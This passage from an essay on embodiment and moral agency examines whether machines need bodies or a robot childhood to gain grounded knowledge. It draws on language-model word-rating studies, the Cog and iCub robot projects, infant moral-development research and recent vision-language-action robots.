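The claim that intelligence doesn't require a body is better supported than the claim that it requires grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and an agent without a body can have them all, then a body isn't necessary. But this doesn't show that grounding is necessary, since something might be intelligent without having all four. Ma and Narayanan try to rule this out by saying that prediction alone would satisfy none of the five definitions. Only the first claim matters for whether a machine needs a body.

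Causal knowledge is a good test of what a body adds, because people often say that we learn about causes by pushing things. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money online. Suppose it raises the price of a small program it sells, and sales fall. The cause may be the price or a public holiday. The agent can find out by raising and lowering the price in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the results. It then learns about a cause by intervening, as a child does when she drops a spoon from her high chair, and a body would have added nothing to what it learned.

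Suppose the agent wants to know how hard one can pull on an old woman's forearm. It can't pull on anything itself, but Ma and Narayanan give it a human who carries out its instructions, for instance when a website requires proof that the visitor isn't a bot. The agent could ask him to help the woman up and report whether she winced. It would learn something, but it would be using his arm, and he would be the one who knew when to stop pulling.

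Ma and Narayanan reply to this sort of case that physical intuition isn't necessary for intelligence, which they understand as mastery of one's own environment, whatever that environment is. An agent that lives on the internet doesn't need to know about forearms. Their reply is reasonable for intelligence but less so for moral agency, since the people a moral agent might harm have bodies. They also set aside feeling, consciousness and the ability to form new goals as features of *human* intelligence, and say that an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent. These features are harder for anyone to set aside in the dispute about moral agents.

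In an appendix, they also concede that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" for a machine to acquire physical intuition. Machines have learned about gravity from images alone, so a body is not necessary in theory, but learning this way is extremely inefficient. So although they argue against the need for a body, they do not rule out Dennett's claim of a practical need for one in the case of physical intuition.

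### People who lack a sense

Helen Keller, Turing's example of a pupil who could neither see nor hear, learned language from her teacher, Anne Sullivan, who spelled words into her hand. Keller went on to take a degree and write books, and she was clearly a moral agent. Her case shows that a person can acquire an adult's knowledge of the world without sight or hearing, but not that she could have done so without a body. In the best-known episode of her education, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. Touch connected Keller's words to things, and it probably taught her some things that most sighted people don't know.

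Research on blindness allows a narrower test, because people can perceive colour only by sight. Psychologists including Marina Bedny have studied what people born blind know about how things look. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people born blind represent colour concepts, and respond to them, much as sighted people do. They must have learned most of this from what others say. People born unable to feel pain can likewise learn about it from descriptions.

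Xu and colleagues also explain why such studies can't settle how much people can learn from language alone. Many of the studies used only a few kinds of word, such as names of colours or objects. And a person who lacks one sense can draw on the others, since touch and internal sensations carry some of the same information as sight. A blind man who has handled many apples can connect the word "red" to how they feel, even if he can't connect it to the colour itself. A language model trained only on text has no senses to draw on, so Xu and colleagues thought it would make a better test.

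### How models rate words

One study compared how language models and people rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. Seven questions weren't directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, or how easily one can picture it. Six asked how much people experience what the word refers to through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight or sensations inside the body. Another five asked how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso, and the rest of the head. The models received nearly the same instructions as the people and rated the words four times.

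The researchers measured agreement by a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-4's median correlation with human ratings was 0.77 on the questions that weren't about the senses and 0.57 on the sensory and motor ones. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.64 and 0.35. Both models agreed closely with people about which words are pleasant, with correlations above 0.90. On actions of the foot and leg, the correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5.

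People disagree with each other too, so the published version also compared each model with individual raters. It counted how often there was no good evidence that a model matched a person's ratings less closely than another person would.

| Model | Non-sensory questions (7) | Sensory questions (6) | Motor questions (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
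| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four models | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images help, the newer models should have improved most on the questions most related to vision, and they did. How closely a question was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. In the preprint, GPT-4's correlation on how easily one can picture a word was 0.91, up from 0.26 for GPT-3.5. Scores on touch also improved, perhaps because images can show how some things feel, such as the softness of velvet.

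GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is only correlated with its training on images, and the models differ in many other ways that their maker hasn't described. Even if the images caused all of the improvement, that would not be evidence that a machine needs a body, because a camera on a shelf could have taken most of them. The improvement suggests that a machine can gain some sensory knowledge from a wider range of recordings, without acting in the world or growing up.

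Ratings are also a strange test of bodily knowledge. A person asked how much she experiences a flower through actions of her torso has to invent an answer, which has little to do with whether she can pick a flower. A model could give perfect ratings without knowing how to move, and a skilled gardener could give odd ones. The ratings measure whether a model knows how people describe their bodily experience. One explanation Xu and colleagues offer for the weak motor results is that people seldom put this aspect of experience into words. A model learns what writers leave unsaid only if it affects the words they do use, and how far people bend their knees to lift a box hardly ever does.

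### Newer models

Some of the gap may be easy to close. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a 2026 article, cites a study in which further training on a sample of the human ratings substantively improved the models' performance. But people with bodies supplied those ratings, and a model might learn how raters use the scale without learning much about smells.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It used different words and questions, so it isn't a strict replication. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch, movement, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.76 on average, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better. Sensory questions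 were still the weak point in the two small models examined most closely.

In the other, more open-ended experiments, the models listed properties or situations they associated with abstract nouns such as "justice", as people had done in earlier studies. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensation and movement, emotion and inner states, social life, and association with other words. The best correlation between a model and people was only 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. For a second set of words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Their answers were much more like each other's than like people's, and larger models did no better.

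The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. People in the first study saw the words in German, while the models were given English translations. The ceiling of 0.97 is also for whole groups of people, and one person's list would presumably fall short of it too. But the second study gave much the same result, so translation can't explain all of the gap.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models contain knowledge of how people connect abstract words with feelings and sensations, since they can report it when asked, but that they don't draw on it unprompted as people do. In two small models, they also found internal features that followed the human ratings more closely than some of the models' own answers did. For a moral agent, whether this knowledge comes up unprompted could matter more than the ratings. The granddaughter doesn't wait for somebody to ask whether pulling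 an arm can hurt. If a helper could answer that question correctly but never thought of it while pulling, we would call him careless and blame him. Still, listing what "justice" brings to mind is very different from handling someone's arm, and nobody has shown that a model that lists few feelings also overlooks people's pain when it makes a decision.

### How hard to hold an arm

Much of what the granddaughter knows is in books, including that old skin tears easily, that old bones break easily, and that it is better to support someone under the forearm than to pull her by the wrist. *The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction*, a 2021 review of how robots learn language, says that a robot should understand that hot things can hurt living beings and that not everyone can lift heavy objects. It argues that a system needs sensors to experience "hot" and "heavy". But a language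 model can state both facts in plain English and apply them to a kettle or a suitcase.

The books don't explain how to turn "gently" into a movement. The granddaughter does this by feeling the arm as she pulls and easing off when something seems wrong. That takes practice and a hand, or at least a gripper with a pressure sensor.

A machine with no hands doesn't know how hard to hold a person's arm, but it also can't grip anyone. If it tells a new care assistant to hold a woman gently, the assistant can judge the pressure by feel. A machine needs to make that judgment itself only if it has hands, and then it can use them to learn. So the morally important knowledge that text leaves out is mostly knowledge an agent needs only when it has a body to learn it with. The agent doesn't have to learn it in infancy or before learning to read, and some robots now get their bodies after learning from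 text.

Sensors alone aren't enough, though. Dennett pointed out that in the robot Cog's artificial skin, a gentle touch and a sharp pain would be the same kind of signal, and the difference would depend on what the rest of the system did with it. A pressure sensor on a gripper likewise outputs a number. The robot has to predict that this much pressure on this arm will cause a bruise tomorrow, and that the woman whose arm it is holding may be too polite to complain. It could learn the first from practice and medical books, and the second from the large amount of text about how people behave.

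The harder cases are those in which a machine makes decisions about bodies it never touches. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to plan the night shift, and the model sends one assistant to lift a man who needs two. The model has never lifted anyone, and the man's form lists only "needs help to stand". An experienced nurse would picture the lift and send a second person. The model might make up for its lack of experience by asking how much the man weighs and whether he can support any of his own weight. It can learn from text to ask these questions, though it might still fail to ask them.

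## The Cog project as a test of learning through infancy

The team that Dennett joined worked on Cog for about ten years, and its published results show how far it got.

Bryson, who worked on the project from 1993 to 1995, recalls that Brooks had meant to work up to human intelligence by building insects, then an iguana, then a cat, and a human only if the cat went well. During a sabbatical in 1992, he decided that he had only one more major fight left in him and went straight to the human. To make the task easier, he would build a two-year-old. *Joanna's Cog Page* (Bryson, 1995), written early in the project, gives a lower aim, the intelligence of at least a six-month-old.

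The difference matters for a moral agent. A two-year-old who is about to pull the cat's tail may first look round to see whether her father is watching, while a six-month-old will pull it without checking.

The proposal by Brooks and Stein includes a chart of what the robots would learn to do between September 1993 and September 1997, from eye movements to "proto language", "imagination" and "multiple-drafts emergence". In Dennett's multiple-drafts theory of consciousness, many processes in the brain interpret events at the same time and keep revising the results, with no single place where everything comes together. According to Bryson, the chart scheduled this form of consciousness for 1996. Brooks and Stein hoped to show that a robot acting continuously on what it sensed would behave more like a person than one that first built an elaborate model of the world.

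The funding agency required dates such as that one. It still rejected the proposal, and the journal version kept the phrase but dropped the timetable. Brooks and Stein also wrote that they could only "scratch the surface" of a few of the problems, and that they expected the main benefit to come from the attempt rather than the finished robot.

### Four reasons to imitate a child

In 1998 Brooks and colleagues organised the work around four themes: development, social interaction, embodiment and integration. They thought all four were essential to human intelligence and that each would make an intelligent robot easier to build. Dennett's argument about labour depends on the second claim.

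*Development* saves work because a learner can reuse old skills in new ones and never has to face the whole problem at once. Newborns see poorly, so they have less visual detail to make sense of, and their eyesight improves as they become able to use more. They also gain separate control of their joints gradually.

*Social interaction* lets a teacher simplify the task, which psychologists call scaffolding. A father teaching his daughter to put on a coat, for example, holds it open behind her so that she only has to find the sleeves. She experiences wearing the coat before she can do the rest herself.

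*Embodiment* lets a person or robot use the physics of the body and its surroundings instead of controlling every movement. Someone putting a heavy jug of milk in the fridge lets it swing from the arm like a pendulum and only has to guide the swing. The team used the same idea to make Cog play with a Slinky, a toy made of a long, loose spring. A simple oscillator drove each joint and responded only to that joint's own movement. The two arms moved independently without the toy, but when Cog held one end in each hand, the pull of the spring brought them into step, although no program coordinated them. Brooks and colleagues also thought a real robot took less computation than a simulated one, because gravity and friction didn't have to be calculated.

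*Integration* means combining the senses so that each can help train the others. Because things that make a noise often move, Robert Irie, a student on the team, used the movement Cog saw to teach it where sounds were coming from. Cog could then turn its head towards a sound.

Of the four themes, only embodiment obviously requires a body. A programmer can give a language model easy material before hard material, and a person can correct its answers. So even if all four themes had proved useful, some of the benefit might have been available without a robot.

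### The machine

Cog's torso stood on a fixed base. A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent movements its joints can make. A joint that only bends, like a knee, has one. The first Cog had one arm and 14 degrees of freedom, and by 1998 it had two arms and 21. In *Humanoid Robots*, Adams, Breazeal and colleagues counted 22 in a later version, with six in each arm, seven in the head and three in the torso.

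Each of Cog's eyes had two cameras. In Brooks and Stein's earliest design, one covered 115 degrees and the other 20. The wide camera could pick up a movement at the side of the room, and the eye could then turn to capture it in detail with the narrow camera. Human eyes similarly turn to bring an object into the small region of sharp vision at the centre of the retina. Cog's eyes could jump to a new target about three times a second.

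Dennett compared the 64 processors in Cog's early computer to 64 Macintosh computers working together, and admitted that Cog still had a "tiny brain". He said the team was betting that this would be enough for Cog to act at human speed, and that the whole project would be "forlorn" if they were wrong by even a factor of ten.

The team also had to decide what Cog should have from birth. Dennett described software that would make faces stand out in Cog's view. Cog would also "want" to keep its "mother's" face in sight and would work to stop her from turning away. Nobody had yet taken the role of mother, but the team had several graduate students in mind, and Cog could have more than one. An inborn alarm would keep it from punching itself in the eye. The team did not plan to give Cog an inborn language faculty, so it would have to learn language "the hard way".

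If people are going to teach a robot, it makes sense to build in an interest in faces, because a visitor who holds up a cup and says "cup" will soon give up if the robot stares at the wall.

### Learning to point

The best-documented skill Cog learned was reaching towards something it could see. Adams and colleagues based the training method on the order in which infants learn to look and reach, and gave Cog no fixed model of its arm or its surroundings.

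1. Cog learned to look. When something appeared off to one side of the picture, Cog moved its eyes to bring it to the centre. By trial and error, it built up a map from positions in the picture to eye movements.
2. Cog learned to turn its head and neck to face whatever its eyes had found.
3. Cog tried to reach. It used another map, from the direction of its gaze to a position of the arm. It produced each arm position by blending a few preset postures, an idea that came from research on the spinal cords of frogs and rats.
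4. Cog watched where its hand ended up. Since it already had a map for looking at things, it could work out how far its eyes would have to move from the target to the hand. It used that distance as the error, adjusted the arm map and tried again.

After a few hours of this, with nobody supervising, Cog could reach effectively for what it saw.

Learning to look before learning to reach made the problem much easier. If Cog had tried to learn both together, it would have had to discover how the target's two coordinates in the image determine nine values, one for each degree of freedom used in looking and reaching. Learning to look first split this into two smaller problems. It also let Cog measure its own mistakes, so nobody had to tell it how far each reach had missed.

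Cog could only blend its preset postures, so it could never learn to reach a place outside the area they covered.

The same software could adapt to a new body. MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot* reports that when the team gave Cog a new head with completely different mechanics and reran the eye-movement program, Cog relearned how to look. An engineer who had worked out the old head's geometry by hand would have had to start over.

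This is a success for developmental learning, and it supports the claim that one skill can make the next one easier to learn. But Cog learned only where its own eyes and arm would go. The map was the same whether the target was a ball or a visitor's glasses, and nothing in the training would have taught Cog that people mind having their glasses grabbed.

### Faces, nods and pokes

To interact with a person, Cog first looked for a face with its wide-angle cameras, moved its eyes to bring the face into the narrow-angle cameras' view, and then found the person's eyes. Brooks and colleagues saw this as a step towards shared attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each can tell what the other is looking at. A child needs shared attention to learn that "hot" refers to the stove and not to the spoon in her hand. When Adams and colleagues wrote their later article, the team was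 still working on detecting eye contact.

Cog could also copy a person who nodded or shook their head. If a colleague asks a woman whether she locked the door and she nods, she has told him something, and she may have lied. Cog's nod couldn't have been a lie, because it only copied a movement and didn't mean yes.

Adams and colleagues knew this was far from learning by imitation, and illustrated the gap with a man showing a robot how to open a glass jar. He rubs his hands together, grips the jar, turns the lid, stops to wipe his brow, glances at the robot and goes on turning. The robot has to work out that turning the lid matters and wiping the brow doesn't. It also has to judge how well its own attempt went and apply what it learned to a different jar. They said this takes knowledge of the social environment as well as the physical one. So a robot needs to know something about people before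 it can learn much from them, which is close to Lenat's view about reading.

The most interesting later work on Cog concerned objects. A yellow toy on a yellow table is hard to see in a single picture, because the picture doesn't show where the toy ends and the table begins. In *Grounding vision through experimental manipulation*, Fitzpatrick and Metta had the robot find the edge by poking. It swept its arm across the table and watched it. When the arm hit something, a patch of the picture suddenly moved, and whatever moved together was probably one object. This gave the robot a good outline of the object, and it could collect views of the object for later use.

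Metta and Fitzpatrick extended this in *Early Integration of Vision and Manipulation*. Once the robot was familiar with some objects, it could recognise somebody else's action by its effect on them. If a toy it had poked before rolled across the table, and the robot hadn't touched it, a nearby hand might have moved it.

Poking is the clearest case in Cog's record of a body supplying knowledge that would have been hard to get from a camera alone. It also relates to something a moral agent needs, since holding people responsible requires knowing who did what. But it doesn't prove that a body is necessary, because programs trained on very large collections of pictures have since become good at outlining objects without touching anything. Poking was a clever, inexpensive solution for a laboratory that had one robot and no such collection.

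### What became of the plan

| Planned in 1993 | What the team reported |
|---|---|
| Move the eyes to a target, follow it and keep the picture steady | Achieved by 1998 |
| Reach for things, grasp them and pass them from hand to hand | Reaching, and some learning to grasp |
| Notice, remember and recognise faces | Finding faces and eyes |
| Recognise objects in general | Learning about particular objects by poking them |
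| Take turns in speaking, then use a simple language | No language |
| Symbols, imagination and multiple drafts | No test of Dennett's theory |

None of the project's main publications describes Cog learning to talk. In 1998, Brooks and colleagues still listed as an open question how the system could learn to communicate with people. In later work at the laboratory, a robot learned the structure of simple activities from a cooperative person, but this fell far short of conversation.

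The main publications also don't describe anyone teaching Cog a norm. The nearest thing was a system that Adams and colleagues were still building to let their robots tell praise from prohibition by tone of voice, which infants can do even in a language they have never heard. If it had worked, Cog might have stopped reaching for visitors' glasses because people spoke sharply when it did. Cog would then have learned which movements to avoid. But it might still have taken a visitor's hearing aid, because it wouldn't have known whether he had objected to losing his glasses, to the noise of the motors or to being touched by a robot.

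Development of Cog had ended by 2003, and the robot is now in the MIT Museum. In 2006, Bryson wrote that the project had never come close to testing Dennett's ideas as the team had hoped, which she found "slightly embarrassing". She rejected the suggestion that Brooks never expected Cog to work, and said he even worried that it might turn out autistic. Everyone knew that the chance of failure was high, but as far as she could tell, only some of the students thought the project was doomed from the start.

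Brooks proposed his own test, telling MIT News (1994) that he would know the team had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. That would have tested whether the students thought Cog could be wronged. People also feel bad about putting down an old dog, so their reaction would not have shown that Cog could do wrong.

### The work nobody took up

In the year Cog began, Dennett hosted a visiting researcher, Nikola Grahek, who specialised in pain. Bryson recalls that Dennett brought him to several meetings and arranged for him to give the team a seminar. Brooks, who supervised lightly, asked the students whether Cog would need something like pain, if only to protect itself, but none of them volunteered.

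Bryson suggests several reasons. The students may have associated pain with suffering and evil, and felt that robots should be free of both. They may also have found it implausible that a machine could feel pain, and would have found it even harder to prove in a dissertation that it did. She thinks she would have been tempted to take the job if she had understood how closely pain is connected with consciousness and how much doctors know about it.

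A later diagram by Adams and colleagues still lists pain among the basic drives in a control system for Cog and Kismet, a robot head with an expressive face. But the diagram mixes working parts with parts still under development, and the article doesn't describe what the pain drive did.

Cog's inability to feel pain matters because pain is one of the main ways children learn about harm. A boy who has trapped his finger in a drawer has a reason to check for his sister's fingers before he shuts it. People who can't feel pain learn much of this from what others tell them, but Cog couldn't understand what anyone told it.

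### What the outcome shows

Cog's record doesn't refute Dennett, because he asked for "years of embodied learning" and Cog never had them. Its eyes and arm trained for hours, whereas a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The team spent the ten years mainly building and rebuilding the robot. They replaced the head, fitted a third generation of arms and wrote new programs, so Cog never went on learning in the same body for a long stretch. The computer may also have been too small, as Dennett had warned it might be.

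The design of Cog's mind may also have been unsuited to childhood. Brooks was known for building robots out of many simple modules that affected one another only in restricted ways. In the original version, the modules had no shared memory, and each stored only which of a few preset states it was in. That is enough memory for a robot insect. But a two-year-old is still forming categories, and Bryson points out that the child must store a great deal of experience before knowing what kind of experience it is. Bryson came to suspect that a skilled adult is more like one of these robots than a two-year-old is. If so, the team made its task harder by choosing to build a robot child.

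The project also never combined Cog's components into a complete system. Marjanovic (2003), who had worked on Cog for years, complained in *Teaching an Old Robot New Tricks* that most projects of this kind develop a few components and neglect how they would all fit together. Brooks and Stein had expected some of this, because students would be pursuing separate research on several robots at once. A student can finish a dissertation on finding faces in a few years, but would not earn a doctorate for spending those years just interacting with a robot, which is roughly what Dennett's proposal required.

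The Cog project was too small to refute Dennett's claim or to support it, but some of what happened counts mildly against him. Cog's programmers entered few facts by hand, but they designed a separate learning problem for nearly every skill. For reaching, they chose the two maps, the order of training, the preset postures and what would count as an error, leaving Cog to learn the numerical values. If every item of a child's knowledge needed that much preparation, raising a robot could take longer than entering the knowledge by hand.

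Dennett needed to distinguish what Cog worked out for itself from what its makers put in, and the team's vocabulary could obscure that difference. Bryson's *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact* defined learning as any process that lets an agent acquire a behaviour it can then perform by itself, and deliberately included the design of hardware. By that definition, Cog would learn to grip when an engineer attached a hand. The definition suits a discussion of evolution and engineering together, but it is too broad for Dennett's purpose.

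Dennett's plan saves labour only if each skill also makes later ones easier to learn, all the way up to skills like promising and apologising. Cog got from looking to reaching, and from finding faces to copying nods. Asked what came next, Brian Scassellati told MIT News, "It's not clear what other tasks will be made easier for Cog". He added that the team had some data suggesting the approach could succeed, and the article mentions Brooks's earlier insect robots, which had learned to walk in a similar way. Their success is encouraging for physical skills like walking, but it provides little evidence about whether a robot could learn to apologise this way.

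By a rough calculation, little work went into the idea. The 1998 paper by Brooks and colleagues has seven authors. If seven people had worked full-time on Cog for ten years, they would have put in 70 person-years, against Cyc's 2,000. The team's size varied and students have other work, so the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even 140 person-years would be only 7% of what Cyc received. Cyc's failure is therefore much better evidence against hand-coding than Cog's is against raising a robot.

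### How children learn norms

Dennett assumed that a human childhood supplies what a moral agent needs to know. Some of that knowledge may be present at or soon after birth. If so, the builders of a robot infant would have to supply it themselves, as Cog's team planned to do with an interest in faces.

In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported evidence that infants prefer those who help. They showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up from below, and another pushed it down from above. An experimenter then offered the baby both characters. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies judge others at six months, before anyone could have taught them to, part of moral judgement may be inborn.

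Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, and argued that the babies might simply have liked the bouncing.

The ManyBabies 4 project, whose results Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published in *Developmental Science*, then repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and 567 of them provided usable data. Of those who saw a climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants saw the characters push an object that showed no sign of trying to climb, and 55.85% of them chose the character that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other.

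This is strong evidence that the preference in the hill experiment is much weaker than the 2007 results implied, if it exists at all. It doesn't prove that infants have no moral preferences. The laboratories had to exclude 44% of the babies they tested, and the preference might appear with a different kind of scene or develop later. But the hill experiment is no longer good evidence that a robot infant would need a built-in liking for helpers. This slightly helps Dennett's case, because it leaves more for the robot to learn in childhood.

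The evidence is firmer for older children. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that most 18-month-olds would help a stranger at least once, for example by handing back a clothes peg he had dropped and couldn't reach. They seldom did so when he had thrown it down on purpose, so they seemed to be responding to his goal. But a child can hand over a peg without thinking that anyone ought to, so helping isn't the same as having a norm.

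Children show that they have norms when they object to what other people do. In a 2008 study, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple made-up game, then had a puppet play it wrongly. The three-year-olds often protested that this wasn't how it was done, while the two-year-olds protested less clearly. In 1981, Smetana found that preschool children distinguish between kinds of rule. They tended to say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but that leaving their things in the wrong place would be all right if no rule forbade it.

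Cog's skills belong to a much earlier age. Babies start reaching for what they see at around four or five months, and Cog's reaching, looking and interest in faces all have counterparts in the first year. Even if the team had achieved everything it attempted with Cog, the result would have been something like an infant too young to be scolded. The project therefore never reached the stage where it could test whether a robot can learn norms by growing up.

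Children reach that stage at about the time they learn to talk, and the two are probably connected. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal tested whether deaf children aged 8 to 13 understood that another person can have a false belief, which most hearing children grasp by about five. Most of the deaf children failed, although their general intelligence was normal. Many deaf children with hearing parents have few people at home who can sign fluently, so they miss years of conversation about what people think and want. Later studies found that deaf children who learn to sign from deaf parents do about as well as hearing children.

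The children who had trouble had bodies, hands, families and a great deal of experience of the world, but they had missed conversation. Knowing when another person is mistaken bears directly on moral judgement, because someone who can't tell will blame a boy for taking the wrong coat when he thought it was his own. This suggests that a body and devoted caregivers would not have been enough for Cog without language.

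Text alone may still not have been enough. When a father tells his daughter that her brother is crying because she took his truck, she is holding the truck and her brother is in front of her, so she can give it back and see whether he stops. A language model can read millions of such conversations without having taken anyone's truck. Cog could have taken the truck, but it might not have understood what the father said.

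## Robots since Cog

Cog's builders started with a body and hoped the robot would then acquire knowledge. Some researchers have kept to that order and built better childlike robots. Many companies that now make humanoid robots start with a model trained on text and pictures, then train it to control the robot's movements. This nearly reverses Dennett's plan, so the results bear on his claim that a childhood is the only practical way.

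### iCub

In 2004 a group of European laboratories planned a robot the size and shape of a two-year-old. Giorgio Metta, who had worked on Cog's poking experiments, was one of the leaders. Sandini, Metta and Vernon (2004) argue in *RobotCub* that cognition "cannot be hand-coded" and needs a body. In their view, cognition involves development, development requires experience, and a system can gather experience only by acting for itself.

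This is a claim of necessity, so it goes further than Dennett did. The claim about acting is the weakest part, because a girl who sees a cat misjudge a jump from her window learns something about cats and ledges while sitting still. If moving her eyes counts as acting, a camera on a motor would be enough of a body.

Cog had 22 degrees of freedom. The planned robot would have 54, including 16 in its hands. It would sit, crawl and pick up things it found on the floor. The designers wanted a light and resilient body because they expected it to fall about as often as a child does. They also meant to give the design away so that many laboratories could work on the same robot, whereas Cog's team had spent much of its time rebuilding its only robot.

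The group largely succeeded in building the body. The finished robot, iCub, is about a metre tall and has 53 degrees of freedom. Laboratories in many countries have worked with it, and teams have got it to crawl, grasp objects and shoot arrows at a target.

A 2015 experiment by Anthony Morse and colleagues shows how a body can help with learning. An experimenter repeatedly showed iCub one toy on its left and another on its right. Then, with both toys out of sight, the experimenter drew iCub's gaze to one side and said "modi". When iCub later saw both toys together, it chose the one it had seen on that side as the modi. Infants did the same. If the learner changed posture partway through, such as from sitting to standing, the effect disappeared for both iCub and the infants. So iCub had linked the word to the toy through the position of its own body, and apparently infants do too.

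The body did make a real contribution there, but the word was only the name of a toy. In another study, published in 2012 by Caroline Lyon and colleagues, people with no training in robotics talked to an iCub as they would to a small child. The robot began with random syllables and after a few minutes could produce some of the words it had heard, such as names of colours. It was learning the sounds of words but not their meanings. These results come from separate experiments, each with its own software, so they don't show one robot building on what it has learned, as a child does when she learns "modi" on Monday and uses it on Tuesday to demand the toy back from her brother.

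More recent work gives mixed evidence on whether learning through a body saves effort. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) trained a neural network to count with a robot arm. With a tenth of the training data, it counted correctly 96.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for networks that only saw the objects. It also progressed roughly as children do. They can first hand over one or two things on request, and only later grasp that the last number they say when counting is the total. Perhaps the arm helps because moving from one object to the next is part of counting.

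The robot in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) needed about 60,000 trials to connect simple actions with simple language. At ten seconds a trial, a physical robot would need about a week of nonstop practice. The robot learned from scratch without a caregiver, so one that had help might learn faster.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats infant development as a source of useful mechanisms, such as reusing old skills in new ones, rather than a timetable robots must follow. It also recommends measuring how much effort tutors put in. Dennett would have needed this figure because his argument was about labour, but reports of robot learning seldom include it.

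### Tong Tong

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020, has tried to develop a childlike AI in simulation instead of in a robot. In January 2024 it presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl in a simulated home. According to the institute, Tong Tong has its own needs and values and sets its own tasks to satisfy them. In one demonstration, a version of Tong Tong with a preference for tidiness straightened a crooked picture without instructions, and fetched a stool if the picture hung too high. It also found a towel to wipe up spilt milk.

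The institute compared this version to a child of three or four. In 2025 it presented Tong Tong 2.0, which it compared to a child of five or six.

These descriptions of Tong Tong come from the institute and from journalists who watched its demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues have also proposed the "Tong Test", a way to judge general AI by its values as well as its abilities, so the institute has designed both Tong Tong and the test. A six-year-old can usually explain why it was unfair to punish the whole class for what one boy did. Outsiders would have to choose the questions and run the test themselves to find out whether Tong Tong can do anything comparable.

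Tong Tong's tidiness is also a problem. If a programmer gives Tong Tong a liking for straight pictures, that liking doesn't come from an upbringing. A simulated childhood would support Dennett's idea only if Tong Tong picked up values that nobody had programmed in, for example by living with a simulated father who sighed at the mess.

### From a sentence to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, describes a system that pairs one with a planner. Both start from Gemini, which has learned from text, images and video. A person can give the robot an instruction such as "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London."

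1. The planner looks up the owner's itinerary and the weather forecast, with permission, and works out which clothes to take.
2. It writes a plan in ordinary language and passes the action model one instruction at a time, such as to put the rain jacket in the suitcase.
3. The action model combines the instruction with what the cameras show and breaks it into pieces that take a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe.
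4. It may then describe a still simpler movement in words, such as moving the gripper to the left or closing it.
5. It turns the description into commands for the robot's joints.
6. The planner checks whether the step has worked, then sends the next instruction or changes the plan.

For the fifth step, Google's earlier RT-2 (2023) simply divided each direction of the arm's movement into 256 intervals and numbered them. The model could then predict the next number much as a language model predicts the next word.

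To teach the system to move, the team added recordings of three robots doing thousands of tasks: a two-armed machine called ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid called Apollo. ALOHA could then do tasks recorded only on the Franka arms, and the humanoid could do some tasks recorded only on ALOHA. This counts against the idea that a humanoid must learn in its own body. The team had little data for the humanoid, and adding recordings from other robots helped it more than it helped ALOHA or the Franka arms.

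Letting the action model write out its intermediate steps also improved its progress on long tasks such as sorting clothes by colour. The team thinks this helps because it's easier to translate "sort the clothes" into "move the gripper left" and then into a movement than to do everything at once. This robot uses language to help produce movement, whereas Cog was supposed to get from movement to language.

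### Concepts before movement

Bakshi accepts that the newest robots learn from real movements and that this is an advance. But the robots interpret instructions using concepts such as "cup", "left of" and "gently", which they got mostly from text and pictures on the internet. Bakshi calls this a "developmental inversion" because a child grips things for months before she hears the word "gently", whereas the robot has the word first and learns later how to move its gripper gently.

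This description is accurate, but it isn't yet an objection, because many people also learn a word before they have the experience it names. A boy may hear about seasickness for years before he boards a ferry, and after an hour in a rough sea he knows what the word means as well as anyone. The order matters only if learning the word first leaves a gap that later practice can't fill.

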